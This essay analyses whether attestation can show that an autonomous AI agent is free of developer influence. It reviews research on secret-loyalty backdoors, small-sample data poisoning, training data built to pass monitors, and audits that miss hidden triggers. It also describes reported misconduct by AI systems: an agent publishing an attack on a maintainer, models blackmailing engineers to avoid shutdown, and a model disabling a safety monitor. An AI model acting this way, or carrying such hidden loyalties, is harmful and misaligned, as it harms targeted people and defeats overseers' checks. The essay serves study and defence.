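Suppose an agent's control loop contains these lines:

```
1   if today() >= date(2027, 3, 1):
2       PROMPT = PROMPT + " Praise product X."
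3   text = model(PROMPT, memory)
4   post(text)
```

Suppose the developer programs the agent to praise product X after 1 March, then launches it in January on a machine that somebody else runs. The agent accepts no messages from outside, and nobody has its password. When it starts praising the product, its measurement still matches the published code. It even meets the strict definition of non-interference with respect to the developer, because nothing the developer does after launch changes its behaviour.

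A verifier who only compares hashes won't notice the rule, but reading line 2 reveals it in seconds. The attestation is still useful because it shows that the running program, and not only the published copy, contains line 2.

A rule that is easy to spot in four lines of code can go unnoticed in a large program. A monthly research digest, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), reports a test on 11 sabotaged codebases from AI safety research. The best AI auditor reached an AUROC of 0.77, which means it would rate a random sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a random clean one about 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Humans with AI assistance did slightly worse. Research code is probably harder to check than an agent's control loop, but a developer who wants readers to believe the code is harmless still has good reason to keep it short.

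### Published and secret prompts

On Moltbook, people shape their agents mostly through text. *When Agents Talk* lists three files, SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, in which owners specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and what it carries over between sessions. It concludes that these agents are closer to "directed personas than independent actors". Such files are important evidence when an agent does harm. Anthropic (2026) describes one such case, in which an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

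If the developer publishes the prompt, readers can see an instruction to praise product X as easily as they could in the code, but they may miss a subtler one. For example, an instruction to admire companies that make all their own parts sounds like a matter of taste, but it promotes a single company if only one in the market does so. Anyone who suspects this can run a private copy of the agent with the published prompt and see which companies the agent favours.

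If the prompt is secret, readers can't check what instructions it contains. The developer can publish the prompt's hash, which would at least show that nobody has swapped the prompt since launch. Readers still wouldn't know how the prompt steers the agent, but if the developer reveals the text years later, they can confirm that it is the original.

A public filter on the output, like those that Jin and colleagues tested, can limit what a secret prompt achieves. One of their filters caught 54% of unsafe content. A developer can also test prompts against a public filter until one gets past it. Praise for a product isn't unsafe, so a filter for unsafe content isn't designed to stop it. An auditor would have to examine the secret prompt itself to catch it, for instance inside another enclave, as in Imamura's design.

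### The choice of model and tools

A developer can name an agent's model and tools without disclosing how those choices affect its behavior. If an agent compares banks but has a tool for opening accounts at only one of them, it will send its customers there, however fairly it reasons. Even when the list of tools is public, a reader has to consider which tools are missing to notice this influence.

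Models come with biases. Qureshi, introducing a podcast episode with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes an effect that Evans calls value leakage. When asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Anthropic's model Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic. Mentioning an investment in Google or OpenAI didn't have this effect, and Claude didn't disclose the bias. There is no indication that anyone deliberately introduced it, but a developer who knew about it and wanted an agent with this bias would only have to choose Claude.

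A developer can also pass on an influence without knowing about it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights so the model seldom refuses a request. Individuals upload most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. All of them differ from the originals, so a user can't easily tell whether the person who removed the refusals also added something. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn of the same danger for coding agents and discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

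### Choosing which copy to launch

A developer can influence an agent without writing anything biased, by running several copies in private and launching the one they like best. Copies with identical code, prompts and models come to behave differently because the model picks its words partly at random, and each copy stores what it wrote and reads it again later. After a week, one copy may have stored many reasons to distrust a certain bank, while another has never mentioned banks.

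Suppose the developer runs 20 copies, and each independently has a 10% chance of developing the trait the developer wants. The chance that a given copy lacks it is 0.9, so the chance that at least one copy has it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The developer launches one of the 20 copies with its memory and deletes the other 19. All 20 have the same measurement, because the measurement doesn't cover memory. Readers can't tell that the other copies existed.

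To be 95% sure of finding the trait, the developer would need 29 copies. If only 1% of copies develop it, the number rises to about 300, which is still affordable for an agent that makes 48 model calls a day.

Selecting among 20 copies can make a trait at most 20 times as likely, because the chance that at least one of n copies has a trait of probability p is at most n × p. That can make a common leaning nearly certain, but it is far from enough to find a copy that happens to obey one particular six-word phrase. The trait must also last. If every copy praises the bank in a random tenth of its posts, a copy that praised it yesterday is no more likely than the others to praise it tomorrow. Selection works on what a copy has stored in its memory or, if the developer trained 20 versions of the model, in its weights.

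A developer can rule out having chosen among memories by publishing code that starts with an empty memory and by announcing the account in advance. TEE_HEE's design helped with the second part by changing the account's password when the program started, so a second copy could not have taken over the account until the first released the password. But a developer could still try 20 prompts in private and publish the one they preferred, and readers would not learn from it what the other 19 were like or what the developer was looking for.

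### What a hash of the weights leaves out

A large model has billions of weights, which together determine how likely each next word is. If the hash of the weights inside an enclave matches the hash of a published file, the weights and the file are the same for all practical purposes. But a hash doesn't show what the weights make the model do. Nor do two different hashes show whether the models are similar, because changing one weight alters the hash as much as substituting another company's model.

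Publishing the weights doesn't solve the problem the way publishing code does, because nobody can identify a purpose by reading billions of numbers. A verifier can instead question the model, examine its internal activity, or look at its training data.

The most feared finding is a secret loyalty, a trained disposition to favour a particular person or group under certain conditions while behaving normally otherwise. Researchers have planted simpler hidden triggers in neural networks since at least 2017, and in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models whose triggers survived safety training. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger were the first to build models with narrow secret loyalties and test whether auditors could find them.

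### How Lamerton and Roger built a loyal model

The researchers started with Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, in versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They wanted each version to be loyal to one politician, whom the paper calls A. If a user revealed extreme views that would benefit A if acted on, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act on them, even by violence or sabotage. In every other conversation, it was supposed to behave like an ordinary helpful assistant.

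The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations of three kinds. In some, the user's views would benefit A and the model encouraged them. In others, the conversation looked similar but the user did not hold such views, and the model refused. In the rest, the user had extreme views that would benefit a different politician, and the model again refused. During training, the researchers penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour in everyday conversations.

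They then tested each model on 200 new conversations that should trigger the loyalty, written by an AI that hadn't helped write the training set. The loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of them at the three model sizes. These may be slight overestimates, because the AI judge sometimes marked responses as loyal when a human didn't. The models seldom revealed the loyalty in other conversations. They did so in at most one in 40 where the user's views didn't match the trigger, and in at most one in 100 where the politician didn't.

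The refusals in the training data made the loyalty so narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them showed the loyalty slightly more often, in 77% of the triggering conversations, but also showed it in 22% of conversations with the wrong views and 19% of those with the wrong politician. An ordinary user of that model would be much more likely to notice that something was wrong.

A simple trigger phrase is far easier to install than this flexible loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for A in response to a fixed sentence about a sunset, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. A developer who wants a secret phrase that works after launch therefore needs far fewer than 60,000 conversations.

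### What the auditors found

Lamerton and Roger tested black-box audits, in which the auditor can talk to the model but can't see inside it. They used five fixed techniques. The plainest was asking the model about its loyalties. Others put the first words of a confession into the model's mouth, or had it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They tried each technique 30 times on each model, with auditors who had different amounts of information:

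| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate, main models | Highest detection rate, models with diluted training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| What triggers this loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| Whom this loyalty benefits | 17% | 3% |

For the diluted models, the researchers mixed the loyalty examples with ordinary conversations so that the examples made up only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of triggering conversations.

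A technique that succeeded 9% of the time would fail 30 times in a row in about one case in 17, so zero detections in 30 attempts don't prove that a technique never works. But five techniques produced no detections on any model. Anyone auditing models like these without knowing the beneficiary should therefore expect to find nothing, and a clean result should hardly lower a verifier's suspicion.

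When auditors questioned the 7-billion-parameter model directly, they exposed the loyalty in 5 of 30 attempts, or 17%. This is more encouraging than it looks, because at that rate an auditor who asks ten times has an 84% chance of exposing the loyalty at least once. For the diluted models, where the best result was one success in 30, ten questions would give only a 29% chance. Lamerton and Roger checked every apparent detection by hand against a definition of the loyalty. An outside auditor would not have that definition and could dismiss a real admission as a strange answer.

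Petri, an AI auditor that invents scenarios and holds whole conversations with the model, did no better without knowing the beneficiary. When the researchers gave it both the beneficiary and the trigger, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal. An auditor therefore has to compare the results with how the model treats other politicians, or with how a similar model behaves without the loyalty training.

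In principle, an auditor could try every combination of beneficiary and trigger. With 200 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 200,000 conversations, and a real list could be much longer. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive. If the agent is supposedly independent, the developer is an obvious first suspect, and testing only for loyalty to the developer would take 1,000 conversations. But this narrower test could miss an agent made loyal to a company in which the developer secretly holds shares.

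These results come from fairly small models whose loyalty didn't appear reliably outside the conversations it was trained for. This inconsistency made the loyalty harder for Petri to trigger, but would also make it less useful to its owner. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make it more reliable. Auditors are better at catching less selective misconduct. In one of Anthropic's audits, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled its misalignment detection, which was obvious from the transcript. Anthropic notes that its work covered only overt sabotage of this kind.

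Examining a model's internal activity may work better than talking to it. Lamerton and Roger didn't try this, but they cite earlier work in which simple measurements of that activity detected hidden triggers. Removing a trigger is harder. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off hidden triggers in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction based on that earlier work did no better than random ones. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but finding it requires already knowing the trigger.

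### Checking the training data

Lamerton and Roger had much more success with the training data. An AI monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset and rated how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. When loyalty examples made up 12.5% of the data, they were five of the seven conversations with the top rating. At 6.25% they were three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. A sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 loyalty examples at these levels, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of them. Finding one is enough to start an investigation, and a monitor could read the whole dataset instead of a sample.

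That only helps a verifier who has the dataset. A developer who planted a loyalty has no reason to hand over the real one, and a hash of the weights doesn't show what data produced them. The verifier would need evidence that the published data, and nothing else, went into the running model. Retraining the model from scratch would provide some evidence, but only if training produces the same weights every time.

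Some ways of adding a trigger leave no training data to check. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a method called Lazarus that needs no retraining. An attacker makes small changes directly to a model, and an agent that uses the model will then carry out the attacker's command when a certain trigger appears.

### How little poison is enough

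People other than the developer can influence a model through its training data, because companies train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison.

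Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

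At that concentration, a monitor would have to read all the training text, because a small sample would probably contain none of the poisoned documents. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the text would contain about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Making a model produce gibberish is far from making it loyal to an attacker, but Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage of training, which turns a model into an assistant. The trigger then made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data. They didn't test whether triggers planted in the first stage would survive the safety training that normally follows. More training on clean text gradually weakened a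 trigger that switched the model's language. An outsider who plants 250 web pages therefore can't count on controlling the finished agent, but its developer can't rule out that control.

### Data that passes inspection

A monitor that reads everything can still miss data designed to get past it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misconduct in fiction and role-play. The setup deliberately favoured Claude, and a company would have other defences. But a developer who trains a model in private and knows which monitor an auditor will use is in much the same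 position as Claude.

Data that is harmless alone can also become harmful when combined with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. When the researchers trained an ordinary copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

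Clarke and colleagues explain why clean data can strengthen a poison. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German. The model tends to link German to the task, which accounts for most of the text, so it answers ordinary questions about other things in English. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

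They express this as a formula for L, the fraction of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With 5,000 poisoned examples, no clean ones, and the values Clarke and colleagues chose (a = 50, c = 1,500), L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1) raises it to about 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at about 0.03. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants to show the shape of the effect, so the close match with the German experiment isn't a successful prediction.

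The effect also occurs with misconduct. Clarke and colleagues trained the same model on examples of cheating at simple tasks, each with a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the examples were honest answers under a normal prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%, while answers under the normal prompt hardly changed. An auditor who tested the cheating examples separately would have concluded that they had almost no effect.

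The effect of clean data depends on whether the clean examples contain the trigger. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), researchers replaced up to half of the bad answers that followed a triggering prompt with good answers to the same prompt, and the unwanted behaviour became weaker in every setup. This is a useful defence for someone who knows the trigger, but someone who doesn't will mostly add clean examples without it, and such examples strengthened the trigger's effect in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The refusals in Lamerton and Roger's data probably worked similarly, by teaching the model exactly which conditions mattered.

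Clarke and colleagues ran their language experiments on two small models and did not test the first stage of training, so nobody knows how large the effect is in the models behind the best agents. Still, the effect means that an auditor can't approve a dataset piece by piece and has to test a model trained on the whole mixture. As before, it is difficult to find a trigger by prompting the model.

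### Why no agent is free of prior influence

A developer might respond by trying to build an agent that nobody influenced before launch, but it is hard to say what such an agent would be. Non-interference has a clear test: delete the developer's actions after launch and see whether the posts change. The same test can't be applied to the developer's actions before launch, because deleting those would leave no agent to examine.

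One can only compare the agent with a different agent. Let P_d(E) be the chance that an agent with design d produces a certain kind of post E, such as praise for product X. The developer's influence on E, measured against some reference design d₀, is

|P_d(E) − P_d₀(E)|.

The natural reference for the rule about 1 March is the same program without its first two lines. The choice of Claude over another model has no natural reference, because every model has its own leanings.

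Leaving the prompt blank doesn't remove human influence, since the agent then has whatever character its model acquired in training. Someone at a company deliberately shaped that character, and some of it came from people who weren't thinking about the agent at all. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic thinks this behavior came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to a news report, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*. The best remedy the company found was additional training on artificial stories in which an AI behaves ethically.

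The developer could draw the prompt at random, but somebody has to write the prompts in the draw. If the agent writes its own prompt instead, its design influences what it writes. Either method makes the developer's influence less direct without removing it. So "nobody influenced this agent beforehand" is false of every designed agent, and any proof of it must contain a mistake.

### Testing for a hidden purpose

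A developer could truthfully make the narrower claim that the agent has no disposition to favour any person, company or cause beyond what its published description discloses. This still allows plenty of influence. An agent whose prompt openly tells it to promote vegetarianism would pass, and so would one whose published code contains the rule about product X. An agent would fail if it had the same rule in a secret prompt or a secret loyalty in its weights.

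This claim deserves testing because evidence can count against it and because it would matter to readers if it were false. Readers can discount what an agent posts about product X only if they know that the agent promotes it.

One good test is to ask an agent to assess the developer's company and a similar competitor on identical facts. The finding about Claude and the investment bubble came from asking the same question about Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Lamerton and Roger compared politician A with others in the same way. Distinguishing an agent that recommends one company 55% of the time from one that recommends it 50% of the time takes about 1,600 answers for each company, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That would be slow on a live agent that posts every half hour, but an auditor with the published code, prompt and weights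 can run private copies and finish in a day. The test finds broad leanings but will miss a loyalty that appears only under conditions the auditor didn't include.

Finding a leaning in an agent doesn't show who is responsible for it. The developer could have planted it on purpose, somebody could have poisoned web pages used in training, or it could be an accident of training. The source matters to the claim that no human controls the agent, though not to a reader deciding whether to follow the agent's advice. Evidence of the source may lie outside the agent. If a developer noticed an accidental leaning and launched the agent because of it, the weights would be the same as if the developer had never noticed. Only something like the developer's notes or messages could show which had happened.

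No search can prove that an agent has no hidden purpose, but a good search that finds nothing can make one less likely. An attestation is valuable here because without it, a developer could give auditors one set of weights and run another. If the model runs inside the enclave and the measurement covers the code, prompt and weights, the auditors' findings apply to the agent that readers see, at least until its growing memory changes how it behaves.

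The seal also makes problems found after launch harder to fix. If auditors find a secret loyalty and the code doesn't allow updates, nobody can remove the loyalty, and the host can only switch the agent off. Auditors therefore need the prompt, weights and training data before launch, while the developer can still change them.

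## Whether the developer remains the agent's author

Every developer shapes an agent before launch, so destroying the passwords leaves open whether its later acts are still the developer's doing. People who argue over whether a developer is the "author" of those acts often use the word in different senses. They may mean that the developer:

- caused the agent to exist;
- chose its aims;
- intended a particular act;
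- is answerable for an act, and so owes other people an explanation and, if it did harm, some repair.

The developer will always have created the agent, but that doesn't settle much, since parents also create a child without being responsible for the crimes that child commits as an adult. The developer also chose the agent's aims, and authorship on that basis lasts as long as the agent keeps them. That could be forever if nobody can edit the agent's prompt, or a few weeks if the agent rewrites its own instructions.

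A developer can lose control of an agent and still have intended what it does, if they formed the intention before launch. The developer who wrote the rule about praising product X after 1 March intended that praise, even if they could no longer stop it by then. If the developer never thought of an act, they never intended it, with or without control. The developer also remains answerable after losing control, because people answer for what they start as well as for what they control. A driver who parks on a hill without the handbrake is answerable for where the car ends up.

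People often remain authors of work they no longer control. A novelist can't change the copies readers already own but is still the book's author. However, the novelist knew what the book said before it was published, whereas a developer launches an agent before it has written anything.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published an 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh on its blog. Willison (2026) reproduces the comment in which the agent linked to the attack and accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent later posted an apology. Shambaugh estimates in his series of blog posts, *An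 AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

Six days after the attack, the person who had set up and run the agent came forward anonymously. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, schedule its own work and blog often. After that, they wrote, they mostly sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

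The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. They said that after the agent reported complaints, they told it only to act more professionally. Read literally, one clause in their statement means that they did tell the agent what to say, but it comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not". They didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days.

They also published its personality file, SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when it was right. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting a model past its safety training.

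Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His record of the agent's activity shows it working day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. Its long posts also followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand.

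This is good evidence that no human was typing, but much weaker evidence that no operator sent a one-line order, because the agent would have worked just as fast after receiving one. To judge whether there was such an order, Shambaugh relies mainly on the operator's word, the apology and the absence of further attacks. He concedes that the operator cannot be verified, could message the agent throughout, and may have invented the file. He supports the 5% with an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. That appears to be Li's figure, which is probably too high.

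### What an attestation could have excluded

Suppose the operator had run the same agent in an enclave, with its passwords and control loop sealed inside.

| Hypothesis | Shambaugh's odds | Could an attestation exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| A human posed as an AI | 5% | Yes, if only the sealed program could post and each text came with proof that a model wrote it |
| The operator directed or approved the attack | 20% | Only in part, and only if the code had no way to receive the operator's messages |
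| The agent acted alone, following a file that the operator had made combative | 75% together with the next row | No |
| The agent acted alone, following a file that it had rewritten itself | 75% together with the previous row | No |

The real agent accepted its operator's messages. An attestation of that software would have shown that the operator could give orders, but not whether they did. It could have ruled out only the possibility of a human impostor, which would raise the probability that the agent acted alone from 75% to 75/95, or about 79%.

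Different code that could not receive private messages could also have ruled out a direct order. Even then, the operator could have written an instruction to retaliate into the file before launch, or urged the agent on from a second GitHub account.

Even a perfect attestation would not have changed the last two rows of the table. Shambaugh doesn't give them separate odds and thinks the truth lies between them. He points to misspelled lines that look human and smoother ones that look machine-written. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added to the file. But the file also contained an instruction for the agent to inform its user of any change, so if the agent wrote those lines and followed that instruction, the operator should have heard about them.

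A measurement taken at launch can't resolve this, because the file could change afterwards. The enclave would have needed to sign the hash of the starting file and log every edit and its source. Such a log could show that the published file was genuine and that the operator had written "Don't stand down", but not that the line led to the attack. To find out, somebody would have to run many copies of the agent with and without the line and compare how often they attacked. They would also need to know which model wrote the post, but the operator had been switching between models from several companies.

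These records also would not show what the operator expected the file to do. The text and its hash would be the same whether the operator wrote it as a joke or hoping for a fight.

### Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers have studied a purer version of this problem, in which someone designs a person to act in a certain way. They usually ask whether the designed person is responsible, and they set their examples in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think people can be free and responsible in such a universe, and incompatibilists think they can't.

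Alfred Mele's best-known case, which Kearns (2011) quotes in *Aborting the zygote argument*, features a goddess called Diana who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) atom by atom. She has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will decide after careful thought to do what brings the event about. Ernie grows up sane, well informed and self-controlled, and does it. The argument then runs:

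1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible.
2. In a deterministic universe, nothing relevant distinguishes Ernie from people who began in the normal way.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Mele himself is undecided about the first premise.

Derk Pereboom uses four cases instead, which Caruso (2014) sets out in full. In each, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish just before he decides. In Case 2, they programmed him at the start of his life. In Case 3, his community's training gave him the same character, and in Case 4 ordinary causes did. Plum responds to reasons in all four cases, and no irresistible desire drives him. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the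 next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible even in Case 4. He adds a variant in which a machine that nobody designed manipulates Plum, to show that a designer isn't essential.

Language-model agents have rough counterparts to the first three cases. A developer's order just before the agent posts resembles the button. An instruction in a hidden prompt, or a secret loyalty in the weights, resembles the programming at birth. Habits learned from public web text resemble the training by Plum's community.

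Pereboom holds that it makes no difference to Plum's responsibility whether the neuroscientists act seconds or decades before the murder. The timing makes no difference to the neuroscientists' guilt either. If they planned the murder, nobody would excuse them because they threw away their equipment forty years before it. By the same reasoning, a developer who plans an act, launches the agent and destroys the keys is still the author of that act.

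The argument doesn't imply that developers author everything their agents do. Pereboom's claim that the cases are alike is about Plum. The cases differ greatly for the people around him, because somebody planned the murder in Cases 1 and 2 and nobody did in Cases 3 and 4.

### Replies from compatibilists

Some compatibilists accept that Ernie and Plum are responsible. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* presents Harry Frankfurt's view as the most uncompromising version of this position. Frankfurt holds that how freely people act does not depend on where their motives came from.

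In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer starts with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie by accident. Their failed contraception clearly has no bearing on whether Ernie is responsible for what he does at thirty. Fischer thinks it would make no difference if they had wanted a child, or even a child who would do exactly what Ernie does. Replacing them with Diana changes nothing about Ernie either. But starting with Diana leads to the opposite answer, and Fischer calls the result a stalemate because he sees no reason to prefer one starting point.

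Michael McKenna similarly reverses the order of Pereboom's cases. He argues that someone who is unsure whether Plum is responsible in Case 4 should remain unsure about each earlier case, back to Case 1. Pereboom answers that a person who is still inquiring should be open to changing their mind because of Case 1.

Frankfurt and Fischer argue that Ernie is responsible, but that doesn't excuse Diana. Both can be fully responsible, just as two people who rob a bank together can both be fully guilty. De Marco and Cyr mention a suspicion that people excuse the manipulated person because they wrongly infer innocence from the manipulator's guilt. A developer who says "the agent decided for itself, so it wasn't me" makes the same mistake in reverse.

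Other compatibilists hold that some histories do remove responsibility. In another pair of Mele's cases, Chuck deliberately turned himself into a wholehearted killer. Sally was gentle until psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's overnight, and she killed a neighbour the next day. Many people blame Chuck but not Sally, although their values now match. A common explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to shape her own values.

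That explanation doesn't help with Ernie, who had no such ability when Diana made him, or with a newly launched agent, which is in the same position. It works better for an agent that is already running when a stranger plants a false memory in it. The stranger then has a better claim than the developer to be the author of what the agent does next. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) agrees with Mele that history matters but favours a positive condition, that the agent must have the right sort of past and not merely lack the wrong sort. A newly launched agent has hardly any past.

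Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a directly manipulated person isn't exercising their own intentional agency, because the manipulator's activity becomes part of the process that produces the person's behavior. The argument fits the ten-line program that posts whatever its developer signs, but it is harder to apply to Rathbun, whose operator may have supplied only a temperament.

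### A designer who can't predict

Diana knows thirty years in advance that one act will happen. Rathbun's operator couldn't explain the attack even after it happened, and *No One to Blame* (2026) reports that observers couldn't either. Most developers of language-model agents, like the operator, can't predict or explain a particular act by their agents.

Manipulation arguments don't need a plan that is certain to succeed, though some philosophers think they fail because nobody could predict a person perfectly, even in a deterministic universe. Kearns describes a version in which Ernie has a small chance of becoming incapacitated every few seconds and otherwise does everything Diana planned. If he does it all, Diana has got what she planned, with some luck. Likewise, a developer whose hidden instruction produces praise for product X in 90% of posts is the author of that praise, even though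 the model generates its words partly at random.

More often, a developer can foresee a kind of act but no particular one. Suppose that a combative agent has a 1% chance of attacking the maintainer each time somebody rejects its code. No one could say which maintainer will suffer. Over 100 independent rejections, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

An operator who knew this would have had good reason to expect an attack on somebody, though they wouldn't have intended the one on Shambaugh. The 1% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this type, which counts in the operator's favour until the day of the attack, when the operator learned what the agent could do.

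The manipulation cases also assume that Plum and Ernie are the sort of beings who could deserve blame. It is unclear whether a language-model agent is. If it isn't, the agent has no responsibility of its own that the developer's design could take away, and the developer can't transfer any to it.

### Lovelace and Turing on originality

An older argument implies that humans are the only authors of what an agent does. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

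Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't carefully calculated what they would do. He thought it was a fallacy to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Later in the paper, he proposed machines that learn and expected that their teachers would know little about what went on inside them.

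Lovelace's point about orders doesn't fit language models well. Rathbun's operator wrote or approved a page of instructions, and the agent produced an essay about a particular man that included false statements. If the operator's account is accurate, nobody ordered that essay. Turing's description of the ignorant teacher is much closer to how such agents work.

However, surprise is weaker evidence of originality than it seems, because it depends on what the observer failed to work out. A die can surprise people without originating anything. A developer's surprise does suggest that they didn't intend the act, but people are often surprised by the results of their own carelessness.

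Turing's remark about the seed is the better reply. If an agent originates nothing because its behaviour grew from training, then a person whose character grew from upbringing originates nothing either. SOUL.md would have to be credited to the operator's parents and teachers. Pereboom might accept a similar conclusion about blame, since he thinks the training in Case 3 removes Plum's responsibility. But anyone who traces authorship back to the developer and no further needs a reason for stopping there, and Lovelace's remark doesn't give one.

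### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

OpenClaw's standard personality file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve". An agent that revises the file for months may end up with aims its developer never wrote and wouldn't recognise. This is the strongest argument that the developer's authorship fades. Similarly, parents shape a child's first values, but by forty the child has usually revised many of them.

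How far it fades depends on whether the starting file still makes a difference. Suppose a combative file gives an agent a 10% chance of publishing an attack in a given month, and a polite one gives it a 2% chance, a difference of 8 percentage points. Both agents then rewrite their files ten times. If each rewrite preserves 80% of the difference, what remains is

8 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.9 points,

and the developer's original choice hardly matters any more. But a combative file could also lead to increasingly combative edits. If each rewrite increased the difference by a tenth, it would grow to

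8 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 21 points,

and the developer's choice would matter more after ten rewrites than it did on the first day, even if none of the original wording were left. An auditor could find out which is happening by running many copies from each file. Counting how many of the developer's lines remain wouldn't answer the question.

There is little evidence about how much agents rewrite their own files. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, the owner of an OpenClaw agent found its file mostly unchanged apart from a short section on what it had learned. Rathbun's file may have changed more. Shambaugh describes one possibility as a random walk, steered by the starting text and whatever the agent came across. The operator said this included Moltbook.

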